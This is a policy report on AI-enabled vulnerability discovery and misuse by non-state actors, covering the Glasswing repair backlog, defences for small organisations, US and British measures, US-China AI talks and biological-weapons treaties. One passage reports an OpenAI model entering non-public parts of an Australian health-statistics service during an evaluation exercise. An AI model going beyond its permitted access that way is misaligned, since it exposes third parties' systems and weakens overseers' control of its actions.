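Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, a German comparison of the two sets of figures, points out that VulnCheck used the ledger's narrower "fixed" label. The choice of label also affects the trend. VulnCheck says that maintainers fixed only 15 more flaws between early September and early November, but the dashboard's total of patched flaws rose by 208, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) reported for September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

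At a rate of 208 repairs every two months, maintainers would need more than three years to patch the other 4,458 flaws Anthropic has reported, not counting any new ones. The real backlog is probably smaller, because that count includes duplicates, false alarms and flaws that maintainers don't think are worth fixing.

The ledger covers only open-source flaws that Anthropic reported itself, so it also leaves out what may be the project's largest benefit, the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and repaired in their own products. But outsiders can't easily check how many flaws the partners fixed. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to this lack of detail in June, writing in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy about the data".

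Some of VulnCheck's other criticisms are stronger. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical in severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. A maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings would have trouble deciding what to fix first. Anthropic had also marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates by November, and 18 of the flaws it had revealed by September had patches before it reported them.

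False alarms can take hours to check. In May, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer program curl, spent hours checking five flaws that Mythos had supposedly confirmed and found only one vulnerability, which was minor. Of 34 later reports from Anthropic that curl published, the project had rejected 19 by November, confirmed six as low in severity and had nine left to assess. Curl now handles less serious reports in public because it receives so many. One project can't show how accurate the model is in general, but this record is much worse than the dashboard's 94.2%. That rate covers only findings that the security firms reviewed, and it counts real flaws as valid even if somebody had already reported them.

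In October, Anthropic launched a free scanning service that sends unchecked findings to open-source projects that ask for them. This gets reports to projects sooner but doesn't help those that are already overwhelmed. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

More careful checking can lead to a much higher repair rate. Cornelißen's own project uses AI to find flaws and verifies each one before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Cornelißen has an interest in making this approach look good, and it might not work as well for thousands of flaws. But the result supports the view that maintainers can act on a modest number of clear reports more easily than on many uncertain ones.

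VulnCheck also argues that the danger was exaggerated, because attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. That number is hard to interpret, because attackers may have had little use for the flaws, or maintainers may have fixed them before attackers learned of them, as the project intended. Neither company is neutral, since VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the models that find them.

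### The argument that defenders gain more

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, think that defenders have historically had the advantage. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that software has for years been better than people at finding certain flaws. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and record which ones make it fail. Symbolic execution engines work out which inputs would lead a program down each possible path.

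Anyone could download these tools, including criminals. Yet they came to be used mainly for defence, partly because organisations that protect software paid for much of their development. Defenders also had better access to the systems they were testing. A company can run a tool on its own source code before releasing a product, while an outsider often has to work from the finished program. Once the company fixes a flaw, every attacker who hoped to use it has to find another.

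Kapoor and Narayanan accept that language models improve on the older tools. But they doubt that the improvement calls for extraordinary restrictions, because society has already coped with automated tools that far exceed human ability to find software vulnerabilities.

The comparison between fuzzers and AI is convincing for finding vulnerabilities, but weaker for misuse by unskilled people. A fuzzer typically produces a crash, and an expert has to work out whether the crash matters and how an attacker could use it. AI agents can increasingly do this analysis too. Untrained criminals could always download a free fuzzer, but they would rarely have known what to do with its results. That fuzzers did not help them much is therefore only limited evidence that AI won't.

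The defenders' advantage also depends on how quickly they can fix flaws. A company with the source code, good engineers and control over updates can use AI to find and remove a flaw within days. An organisation that only uses the software has none of these, and must wait for the supplier to release a fix before it can start installing it.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect an easy transition. They recall a period when attackers gained a large advantage and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also say AI will pose real risks to schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and that Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants are not enough to protect them.

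### Organisations that cannot repair at that speed

A small school district may have only one or two people to look after every computer, with no time to read security bulletins. A water company may control its pumps with decades-old equipment, and a hospital may need the manufacturer's approval before it changes the software on a medical device. These organisations need more staff, newer equipment or somebody else to do the work, because buying a better tool for finding flaws would not be enough for them to keep up.

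Small organisations used to have some protection because skilled attackers were scarce and could earn more elsewhere. AI weakens that protection by making attacks cheap. If a successful attack costs about $42, as in AISI's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an attacker can afford to attack many organisations that would not have been worth a professional's time.

Unskilled attackers may not need new flaws either. Systems for managing websites, mainly WordPress and its add-ons, accounted for a third of the flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of 2026. Small firms, clubs and schools often run such sites and don't update them for years. For an amateur attacking a school's site, a published flaw that the school hasn't patched is as useful as one nobody else knows about, and much easier to find.

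Installing patches quickly is therefore especially valuable against amateurs. About 23% of the exploited flaws in Garrity's study came under attack on or before the day they were published, when users could often have done little to patch them. But half of all the exploited flaws came under attack more than 80 days after publication, so an organisation that installed patches within two weeks would probably have avoided many of these attacks, provided that a patch existed.

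AI probably favours defenders who write and control their own software, at least once they have cleared the backlog of old flaws. It is more likely to favour attackers when the target depends on old systems and has few technical staff. Averages can hide this difference. For example, Microsoft could fix a record number of flaws in the same month that a rural hospital installs none of the patches.

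### Defences that do not depend on restricting AI

Some of the most useful measures require little from the organisation they protect. Suppliers can sell products with secure defaults, meaning that the safest settings are already on. For instance, a new router would have a unique password, and an email service would require a second proof of identity at login. This second check, called multi-factor authentication, can stop an attacker who has stolen a password and doesn't need a software flaw to get in. Secure defaults help a busy school more than optional settings do, because staff don't have to find the settings and turn them on. Suppliers may resist secure defaults because they can make products less convenient and increase support calls.

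Automatic updates shorten the time between a security fix's release and its installation. They work well for phones and web browsers, where a failed update is usually a nuisance. They are riskier for machines that cannot safely stop. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Suppliers can reduce this danger by sending an update to a small share of users first and making it easy to reverse. Hospitals and utilities can use a separate network for machines they cannot update, so that an intruder who gets into the office email can't easily reach those machines.

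Small organisations can share defences that none of them could afford alone. One team can watch the networks of a hundred schools for intruders, and an internet provider can block known malicious sites for all its customers. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, recommends AI systems that learn what normal activity looks like and react to anything unusual. Banks already use similar methods to catch fraud. Nouri argues that small utilities, schools and local governments would need tested tools, instructions and public support to use such systems. However, an intruder who breaks into a shared service may reach many of its customers.

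These services need steady funding. The MS-ISAC centre used to give American state and local governments free warnings and monitoring, and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA paid much of the cost. CISA ended its support in September 2025, and the centre moved to paid membership. The smallest local governments may find the fees hardest to afford, though they have the most to gain from sharing.

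Funding open-source maintainers helps everyone who uses their software and directly addresses the bottleneck in repair. Anthropic supports Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers sort and process reports of flaws. Paying for people's time is probably more useful now than paying for more scans. Companies and governments could also attach a tested patch to each report, although a maintainer would still have to review it. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest extending bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, beyond technology companies' products, but without money for repair, bounties could lengthen the backlog.

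Backups limit the harm when other defences fail. Criminals who lock an organisation's files and demand payment often try to destroy its backups too, so at least one copy should be offline. A hospital that makes such a copy every night might lose a day's records instead of all of them. Restoring hundreds of computers could still take weeks if nobody has practised. Recovery exercises show which systems have to be restored first, whether the backups work, and how staff would treat patients using paper records in the meantime. But a backup cannot make stolen medical records private again, so organisations still need to keep intruders out.

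### The American order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order intended to speed up several of these steps, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave CISA's parent department 30 days to issue instructions to strengthen federal networks and help others obtain defensive tools, including the strongest AI models where appropriate. The organisations meant to benefit include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

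The order also directed the Treasury to work with security agencies and companies that volunteer to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. A clearinghouse is a central body that coordinates the search for flaws, checks the results, and decides which repairs are most urgent. It could stop several companies from separately reporting the same flaw to a maintainer. The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger suggest that this is a real problem.

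The White House launched the clearinghouse in mid-July, about two weeks late (Egypt Independent, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, 2026), under the name Gold Eagle (PYMNTS, *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI Cybersecurity Initiative*, 2026). In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government's promises were overblown, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. If attackers exploit only a small share of flaws, a hospital with two technicians gains a lot from knowing which ones are urgent, although the technicians still have to install the patches.

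The weakest part of the order is its funding. It provides no new money, so agencies have to carry it out with whatever Congress gives them. It asks the budget office to look for existing grants that could go to developers of AI tools for detecting flaws. AI has already sped up detection more than any other stage, so the money would probably do more good paying for repairs, new equipment or staff at under-defended organisations. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to such organisations, which is more concrete than anything the order offers them.

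The order relies on CISA to reach hospitals and utilities, but the administration wants to cut the agency's budget, which makes that harder. In November, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the White House had left CISA out of public discussions of a new AI task force. Experts warned that without the agency, the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators.

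The task force met on 12 November and discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was then close to expiring. If it lapses, companies may become more reluctant to tell the government about attacks, which would leave the clearinghouse with less information.

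### How British guidance compares

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concentrates on basic protection that any organisation can adopt. Its Cyber Essentials scheme has five parts: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, control over who can log in, and protection against malicious software. To be certified, an organisation must install patches for serious flaws within 14 days of release. The centre also offers free warnings of possible break-ins and a free tool for rehearsing the response to an attack.

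In the most urgent cases, a recent CISA directive sets a stricter deadline, giving federal agencies as little as three days to patch a flaw when, for example, attackers are already exploiting it. The directive binds only those agencies, so American hospitals and schools don't have to follow it. Cyber Essentials is open to everyone but mostly voluntary, although the British government requires a certificate for some of its contracts.

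The British approach suits the threat from unskilled attackers fairly well, because its five controls block many common attacks and don't require an organisation to know about the latest AI model. The American clearinghouse could do more about newly discovered flaws in software that millions of people use. A country could easily do both, since the clearinghouse mainly helps the people who repair software and the British controls help those who run it. But certification doesn't give a hospital the money to buy a new scanner, and an organisation that now takes three months to install security updates would find it hard to do so within 14 days.

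## International cooperation against misuse by non-state actors

Each government depends partly on controls in other countries, including countries it regards as rivals. A hospital that follows all of its own government's security advice can still be attacked by a criminal who lives in one country, uses a model from another and rents computers in a third. A customer turned away by an American DNA supplier can try a foreign one, and an epidemic that starts where there are few laboratories will soon reach places that have many.

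### Why rivals might help each other

In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that the United States and China both want to stop attacks by non-state actors that use AI, and are best placed to do it. Their companies make most of the strongest models, and both countries have power grids and banks to protect. If only one country insists on safeguards, attackers can use models from the other, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage".

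Chan's essay appears with replies from other American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue that Brookings runs with Tsinghua University in Beijing. One of them, Zheng Lefeng, thinks this subject should be easier than most, because the aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from third parties, not to hold back either country's AI. In practice the two are hard to separate. A Chinese open-weight model that an amateur might misuse is also a product its developer uses to compete abroad, so a rule against publishing it would hurt China's commercial interests even if Beijing fears terrorists as much as Washington does.

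The common interest is strongest for contagious diseases, since no government could count on an epidemic staying in a rival's territory. It is weaker for hacking, because a gang can live in one country and rob only people in others, and some governments tolerate or employ such gangs. But Chan warns that attackers might make an attack look like another state's work. This should worry any government, since the victim could then retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

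### What cooperation would require

Governments can cooperate in ways that range from a phone call to a treaty with inspectors:

| Form of cooperation | What governments would have to do | How it could help against non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Tell each other quickly about serious events | Gives the other side time to react and prevents confusion about who is responsible |
| Joint testing | Share test methods or test the same models | Shows whether a model could guide a novice |
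| Common release standards | Hold developers to the same conditions before they publish weights | Delays the spread of dangerous capabilities |
| Shared screening rules | Make DNA suppliers check orders and customers in similar ways | Leaves fewer suppliers that would fill a dangerous order |
| Police and intelligence work | Exchange evidence about suspects | Can stop someone who is already preparing an attack |
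| Aid to less prepared states | Pay for equipment, staff and training | Helps contain an attack wherever it starts |
| Binding limits | Restrict their own AI industries and accept inspections | Slows the arrival of new capabilities for everyone |

The most important political factor is how much a government loses if its partner cheats. A government loses little by sharing its test methods with a partner who ignores them, but if it obeys a binding limit that a rival secretly breaks, it could fall behind in a technology that its economy and army need.

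*Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, proposes that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. Many governments could probably accept this principle as a common release standard. They would find it harder to agree on who judges the evidence, because the judge's strictness would determine whether releases are delayed by months or go ahead as before.

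### The American and Chinese talks

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the United States sent technical experts while China sent mostly political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion drifted into trade and politics. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither made his promise conditional on the other's.

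Talks between the US and China restarted after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Following President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed only that the governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The statement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) mentions development and better governance, but not a protocol or non-state actors.

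According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the countries' trade negotiators were doing most of the coordination on the subject at that point. These teams meet often, so they are a dependable channel. But they may be tempted to trade safety measures for commercial concessions, and few of them know how to test a model for biological risks.

The firmest commitments date from Xi's visit to Washington on 23–25 September. The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, a further exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced nearly the same terms but called the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Neither version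 mentions non-state actors or the protocol that Bessent had described in May. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

Bessent gave more detail on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. These were American expectations, and China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither subject.

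Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi also asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks.

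The next day Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying this to any military decision at one point and only to major operations at another. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not include the agreement, and more than a week later Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. Even a precise pledge would not address misuse by amateurs, because it would apply only to armies.

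It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions a session of the dialogue. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the incident channel would cover

As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which events they would report, or what either side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In the article, Christopher LaRoche compares the channel to Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow and warns that without common criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

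In an accident in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health-statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, a prompt call from the US government might prevent a crisis.

Three other kinds of event matter more for misuse by non-experts. A company might catch a customer planning an attack in another country, thieves might steal a model's weights, or testers might discover that a newly published model gives novices dangerous help. Bessent has described the channel as a way for a government to report serious incidents involving its own models. That would probably cover the theft, but it is unclear whether it would cover the other two. When someone misuses a downloaded model on a private computer, the developer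 usually has nothing to report.

The threshold for a warning is difficult to set. If officials had to report every attempt at misuse, important warnings would get lost among thousands of trivial ones, but if they reported only confirmed mass-casualty plots, most warnings would come too late. A short list of reportable events, with a deadline for each, would be easier to apply than a general term like "serious".

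### Exchange or negotiation

Experts disagree about whether the talks should involve bargaining. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would somewhat constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain America's. The industry analyst Paul Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism in which the governments define red lines, for instance on biological misuse and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both ideas are too ambitious for now. They want technical experts to meet regularly and share what they know about a few risks, without either side making concessions.

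They borrow the word "parallel" for this from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each country would adopt a measure because it expects to benefit, whatever the other does. The disagreement is therefore about whether the useful measures benefit a country that takes them alone. Many of them do. A Chinese developer that removes hazardous biology from its training data lowers the risk of an epidemic in China and also protects Americans. Holding back a model that would have won customers is different because the developer bears the cost alone, so it may need a promise that its rivals will wait too.

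MacCarthy and Schonander also advise the United States not to use the talks to press China to restrict open-weight models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. They note that nearly all Chinese models are open and that the Trump administration praised open models in its AI plan of July 2025. Their advice is sensible for keeping the talks going, but it means not seeking restrictions on the most likely route for non-experts to get a dangerous capability. The two countries could still discuss technical ways to make open models safer, which they favour. China's draft export controls suggest that Beijing wants some say over open releases, so its officials may have their own reasons to ask how other countries test models before publication.

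### Resolution 1540

Governments already have a legal duty to stop non-state actors from obtaining weapons of mass destruction. The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes it binding on every member state, including those that never joined the treaties on these weapons.

States must not support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid anyone to make, acquire, possess, transport or use such weapons for terrorist purposes, or to help or finance an attempt. They must also control related materials by accounting for them, guarding them, and checking borders and exports.

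The resolution does not mention AI, but most of it still applies when AI is involved. A person who tries to make a biological weapon breaks the laws that the resolution requires states to pass, whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a library. A government could also cite the resolution to justify requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders. Its definition of "related materials" includes technology on a country's own control list that could help someone design or produce such a weapon, so a state could arguably add certain biological AI tools to its list. The resolution does not cover ordinary cyberattacks.

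The resolution's main weakness is enforcement. It asks for "appropriate" and "effective" measures and leaves much of the detail to each state. A Security Council committee collects national reports and matches countries that need help with countries that offer it, but it does not investigate or prosecute violations. More than 180 states have filed at least one report, but a report that a law exists does not show that the state has police and customs officers who can apply it.

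The resolution helps against misuse by non-experts mainly by giving governments a reason to act now. They could agree on what counts as adequate control of synthetic DNA without writing a new treaty. But any of the Security Council's five permanent members could block a proposal to add AI to the resolution's duties.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Nearly all countries belong to it. Article IV obliges each member to prevent these activities anywhere under its control, whether by private individuals or government laboratories.

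Unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Members spent years negotiating a system of declarations and visits, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets. A small support unit in Geneva now collects annual reports, but these are voluntary and many members don't submit them.

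In his reply to Chan's essay, Michael O'Hanlon explains why verification is hard. Biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive sites that made other kinds of arms control easier. The same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, so finding it proves little about its owner's purpose.

The Biological Weapons Convention's lack of inspectors matters less for misuse by amateurs than for secret state programmes. Under the 2001 draft protocol, inspectors would have visited facilities that governments had declared, which would not have included a room rented by a lone attacker. To find such an attacker, a country needs suppliers who report suspicious orders and police who follow them up. The convention could help most if its members agreed on what Article IV requires of them in practice, such as licensing high-risk laboratories.

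In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. Software might help analysts compare trade records, publications and satellite images, but it could not get them into a laboratory if the host government refused entry. It would also have the same difficulty as human inspectors in telling defensive research from offensive research.

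After an attack, members of the Biological Weapons Convention can bring a complaint to the UN Security Council, and they must help any member that the Council finds has been endangered by a violation. The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate an alleged use of biological weapons. They could establish whether a state was responsible, which would matter a great deal if the attacker had tried to blame one.

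### Joint work by AI institutes

National AI institutes can test models without settling any of these disputes. Britain and the United States completed a joint assessment of Kimi K3 before its developer published the weights. A larger group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in November 2024 to share research and develop common tests. Its first members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China.

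Common tests would help institutes counter misuse by non-experts. If one institute finds that a model can coach a beginner through a dangerous task, the others can warn their DNA suppliers or network defenders without repeating the work. Institutes can also share the cost of laboratory trials involving novices, and test safeguards in languages the developer has neglected, where refusals may be less reliable.

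The institutes have little power over what happens after a test, since they mostly depend on developers' cooperation and cannot delay a release by a company in another country. China's absence is also a serious gap, because its companies publish most of the strongest open models. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that a bilateral exchange could grow into what the OECD calls a trans-governmental network, a wider group of specialists who meet regularly. China wouldn't need full membership at first, because American and Chinese testers could start by each running the same harmless practice test and comparing how they scored it. This would show whether they measure the same thing without revealing anything sensitive.

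### The UN's AI bodies and the Manchester Compact

The UN created two bodies for AI in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and summarises the evidence on AI's risks and benefits to inform policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments and other groups, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military uses of AI.

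Zheng wants China and the United States to add misuse by non-state actors to the work of both bodies and connect it with the UN's efforts against terrorism. The panel could usefully report regularly on how much AI helps novices, since a government with no testing institute may otherwise have to rely on companies' reassurances or alarming headlines. Neither body can order a state or a developer to do anything.

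Britain proposes using a smaller forum, the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, India and Russia. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

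Disclosure and independent checks are the parts of the compact useful against misuse by non-experts, while human oversight is mainly a response to loss of control. If G20 members required developers to report serious misuse and let outsiders test new models, including open ones, the rule would cover nearly every company close to the frontier. The compact is still a proposal, so it is unknown whether it will go that far. The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not binding. Trump's stance in Shenzhen also suggests that the United States would resist anything resembling global regulation.

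Britain's position also weakens its case a little. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill. Other governments may reasonably ask why they should promise independent checks before Britain has made them compulsory at home, and governments could keep raising this objection with one another for years.

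China has proposed a world AI cooperation body, and members of the G7 have discussed an American-led coalition to shape AI rules. If rival groups write different standards, developers may follow whichever are easier to meet.

### Lewis's objections

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, calls demands for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons disconnected from reality.

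Lewis argues that shared fear led American and Soviet leaders to a generation of arms agreements, because they remembered the Second World War and had come close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. AI has produced no comparable experience. Lewis adds that China and Russia seem unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously, and that China apparently believes it can manage them without slowing down.

Mutual distrust makes cooperation harder. Lewis warns that China might use negotiations to hold back the United States, and recalls that in talks on conventional weapons China proposed thresholds that covered American arms but not its own. American officials give China similar reasons for suspicion. Bessent praised the Shenzhen agreement, but in the same interview he said that America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was to keep its lead, and he welcomed tighter limits on chips.

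Lewis's third subject is verification. Past proposals for biological controls even considered restricting breweries, because the equipment for making beer can also grow bacteria. Without a country's consent, outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence, which can badly mislead them. In 1998, for example, the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan on the basis of satellite images and a soil sample. Lewis describes the suspicion as biological, although American officials spoke of a chemical-weapons ingredient, but the example still supports his point about remote evidence.

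Each additional party also makes agreement harder. If each government had an independent 90% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be 81% with two governments but only 12% with 20. The real odds differ because governments influence one another, but Lewis is right that a UN negotiation would probably end in weaker terms than a bilateral one. He also doesn't want companies to take part as equals, since their presence could turn negotiations into seminars.

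Lewis thinks the danger is smaller than many people fear, because biological weapons are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. He counts only two small attacks, leaving out the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, and Japan's use of biological weapons in China during the Second World War. Unpredictability and the risk of infection may deter an organised group that wants to control the result, but they are less likely to deter someone who wants to cause mass deaths and doesn't mind dying.

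Sceptics could add that sharing intelligence requires governments to agree on who counts as a malicious actor. A state might use the channel to ask for information about dissidents or journalists. If a government secretly works with criminal hackers, telling it what investigators know may alert the suspects.

These arguments are very strong against a treaty that limits AI development. Nobody can confirm that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, and no country has said what it would do to a great power that broke such a treaty. Lewis's claim that China would not engage looks less certain than it did in August, since Beijing agreed to a dialogue and a channel within four weeks. But both agreements are vague, which supports his view that neither government yet fears this danger enough to give up much.

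### Cooperation that needs little trust

Most of Lewis's objections concern promises that one side could secretly break. The objections apply much less to measures that benefit the country that takes them or that the other side can check for itself.

If an American company fixes a flaw in software that Chinese hospitals also use, both countries become safer, and engineers in either can examine the patch. MacCarthy and Schonander note that Project Glasswing included no Chinese institutions and that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. They consider such access politically impossible for now. Chinese defenders can still benefit from published fixes, and a security team in either country can report a flaw to a foreign supplier without sharing the model that found it.

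Governments can also publish general methods for testing models while keeping the hazardous questions secret. Testers elsewhere can try these methods to see whether they work, and little harm follows if they don't.

Some international tools for DNA screening already exist. An international standard for gene synthesis, published in 2024, covers biosecurity checks, and IBBIS, an organisation in Geneva, distributes free screening software. Because so many suppliers of gene-length DNA are in China, common rules that covered them would close a much larger gap than another American rule could. Testers can check compliance by placing orders, which requires no access to government laboratories. Scientists at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University have already cooperated on related questions, helping to write a code of conduct for biologists that an international network of science academies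 endorsed in 2021.

Joint police work requires more trust, but officers can limit it to one case at a time. The September results include joint investigations into drugs and their chemical ingredients, which led to the arrest of dozens of suspects in the two countries. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said afterwards that the presidents had told their law-enforcement agencies to keep working together against transnational crime, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). A suspicious DNA order resembles a suspicious chemical order in that both involve a supplier, a shipment and an address, but the comparison is weaker for someone who acts entirely online.

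Chan proposes that the two governments also share patterns of behaviour and examples of prompts from people who have tried to misuse AI. They could start with patterns alone, because a description of how fraudsters disguise their requests helps another company improve its filter without identifying anyone. Sharing names should require evidence of a specific crime, partly to protect dissidents.

A UN cybercrime convention that opened for signature in October 2025 would require its members to preserve electronic evidence and help one another obtain it. It takes effect once 40 states ratify it. Human-rights groups object that repressive governments could use it to pursue critics abroad. The older Budapest Convention provides for similar cooperation, but neither China nor Russia belongs to it.

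Qi Haotian, another participant in the Brookings dialogue, recommends small steps like these because officials learn from repeated contact whether the other side keeps its word. O'Hanlon, however, doubts that good practices will be enough unless the major powers act with a shared purpose. Small steps can make it harder for an amateur to turn a dangerous model's output into an attack, though they will not stop a company from publishing such a model. Governments can begin them without waiting for relations to improve.

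### Countries that rely on open models

Most countries have no frontier developer and will be affected by the decisions of American and Chinese companies. For many of them, open-weight models are the best available option. A university in Nairobi or a ministry in Jakarta can adapt one to local languages, and nobody abroad can switch it off the way the American government in effect switched off Fable 5 in June.

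These countries also have reason to worry about misuse. In 2025 UNIDIR, the UN's research institute on disarmament, started a project on the subject. Its researchers planned to map how malicious actors could gain access to AI, then assess whether existing non-proliferation and arms-control arrangements could reduce the risk (*Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence*, 2025). *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, November 2026) examines the growing risk that malicious non-state actors will obtain open-source AI, and concludes that policy has not kept pace with innovation. The timescales support this conclusion, since open models catch up within months and diplomats can spend years on a single agreement.

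A restrictive international rule could cut off schools and hospitals in poorer countries from newer and better models, while criminals kept the models they had already downloaded. Qi therefore wants any controls to target clearly defined dangerous uses, and warns that broad restrictions would widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

China has been quicker to appeal to this interest. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. A government that depends on Chinese models for its public services is unlikely to support an American proposal to restrict them unless someone offers it an alternative. For the same reason, these partners could have some influence in Beijing. If they asked for safety tests before each new release, Chinese developers could not dismiss the request as an American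 attempt to hold them back.

Help with defence is easier for such countries to accept than restrictions. Donors could pay for sequencing machines and the staff to run them, for a national team that responds to cyberattacks, and for lawyers who can draft screening rules. Resolution 1540 already invites countries with the means to assist those without, and UNIDIR keeps a database of national laws under the Biological Weapons Convention that a ministry can use as models. Funding has to continue after the initial purchase, because a sequencing machine is useless once supplies run out or the only trained technician leaves.

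Donors would benefit too, because an outbreak in a town with no laboratory can spread abroad before anyone identifies it. A rich country can protect its own people by paying for a laboratory there, and it doesn't need to trust the local government much, because it can ask for the test results.

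## Choosing a mix of measures

Governments cannot pay for every defence at once, and some measures work against each other. For example, a ban on open-weight models would take away a tool that small security teams use to protect their networks. Officials therefore have to decide how much to rely on keeping a capability from spreading and how much on coping with it once it has.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

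*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers one way to organise that decision. It divides the path from an AI model to serious damage into five steps. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, and somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm. This leads to an initial harm, such as an intruder getting into a hospital's network, and then to a wider impact, such as patients going without treatment.

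Measures at the first two steps change what AI can do or who can use it. Adaptation leaves both unchanged and reduces the damage that follows. Bernardi and colleagues compare this with climate policy, in which countries cut emissions but also prepare for the warming they fail to prevent.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" distinguishes three kinds of adaptation. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive before anyone attempts it, either by denying attackers something they need or by making punishment likely enough to deter them. Defence makes the attempts that still occur less likely to succeed. Remedy limits the damage after an attempt has succeeded.

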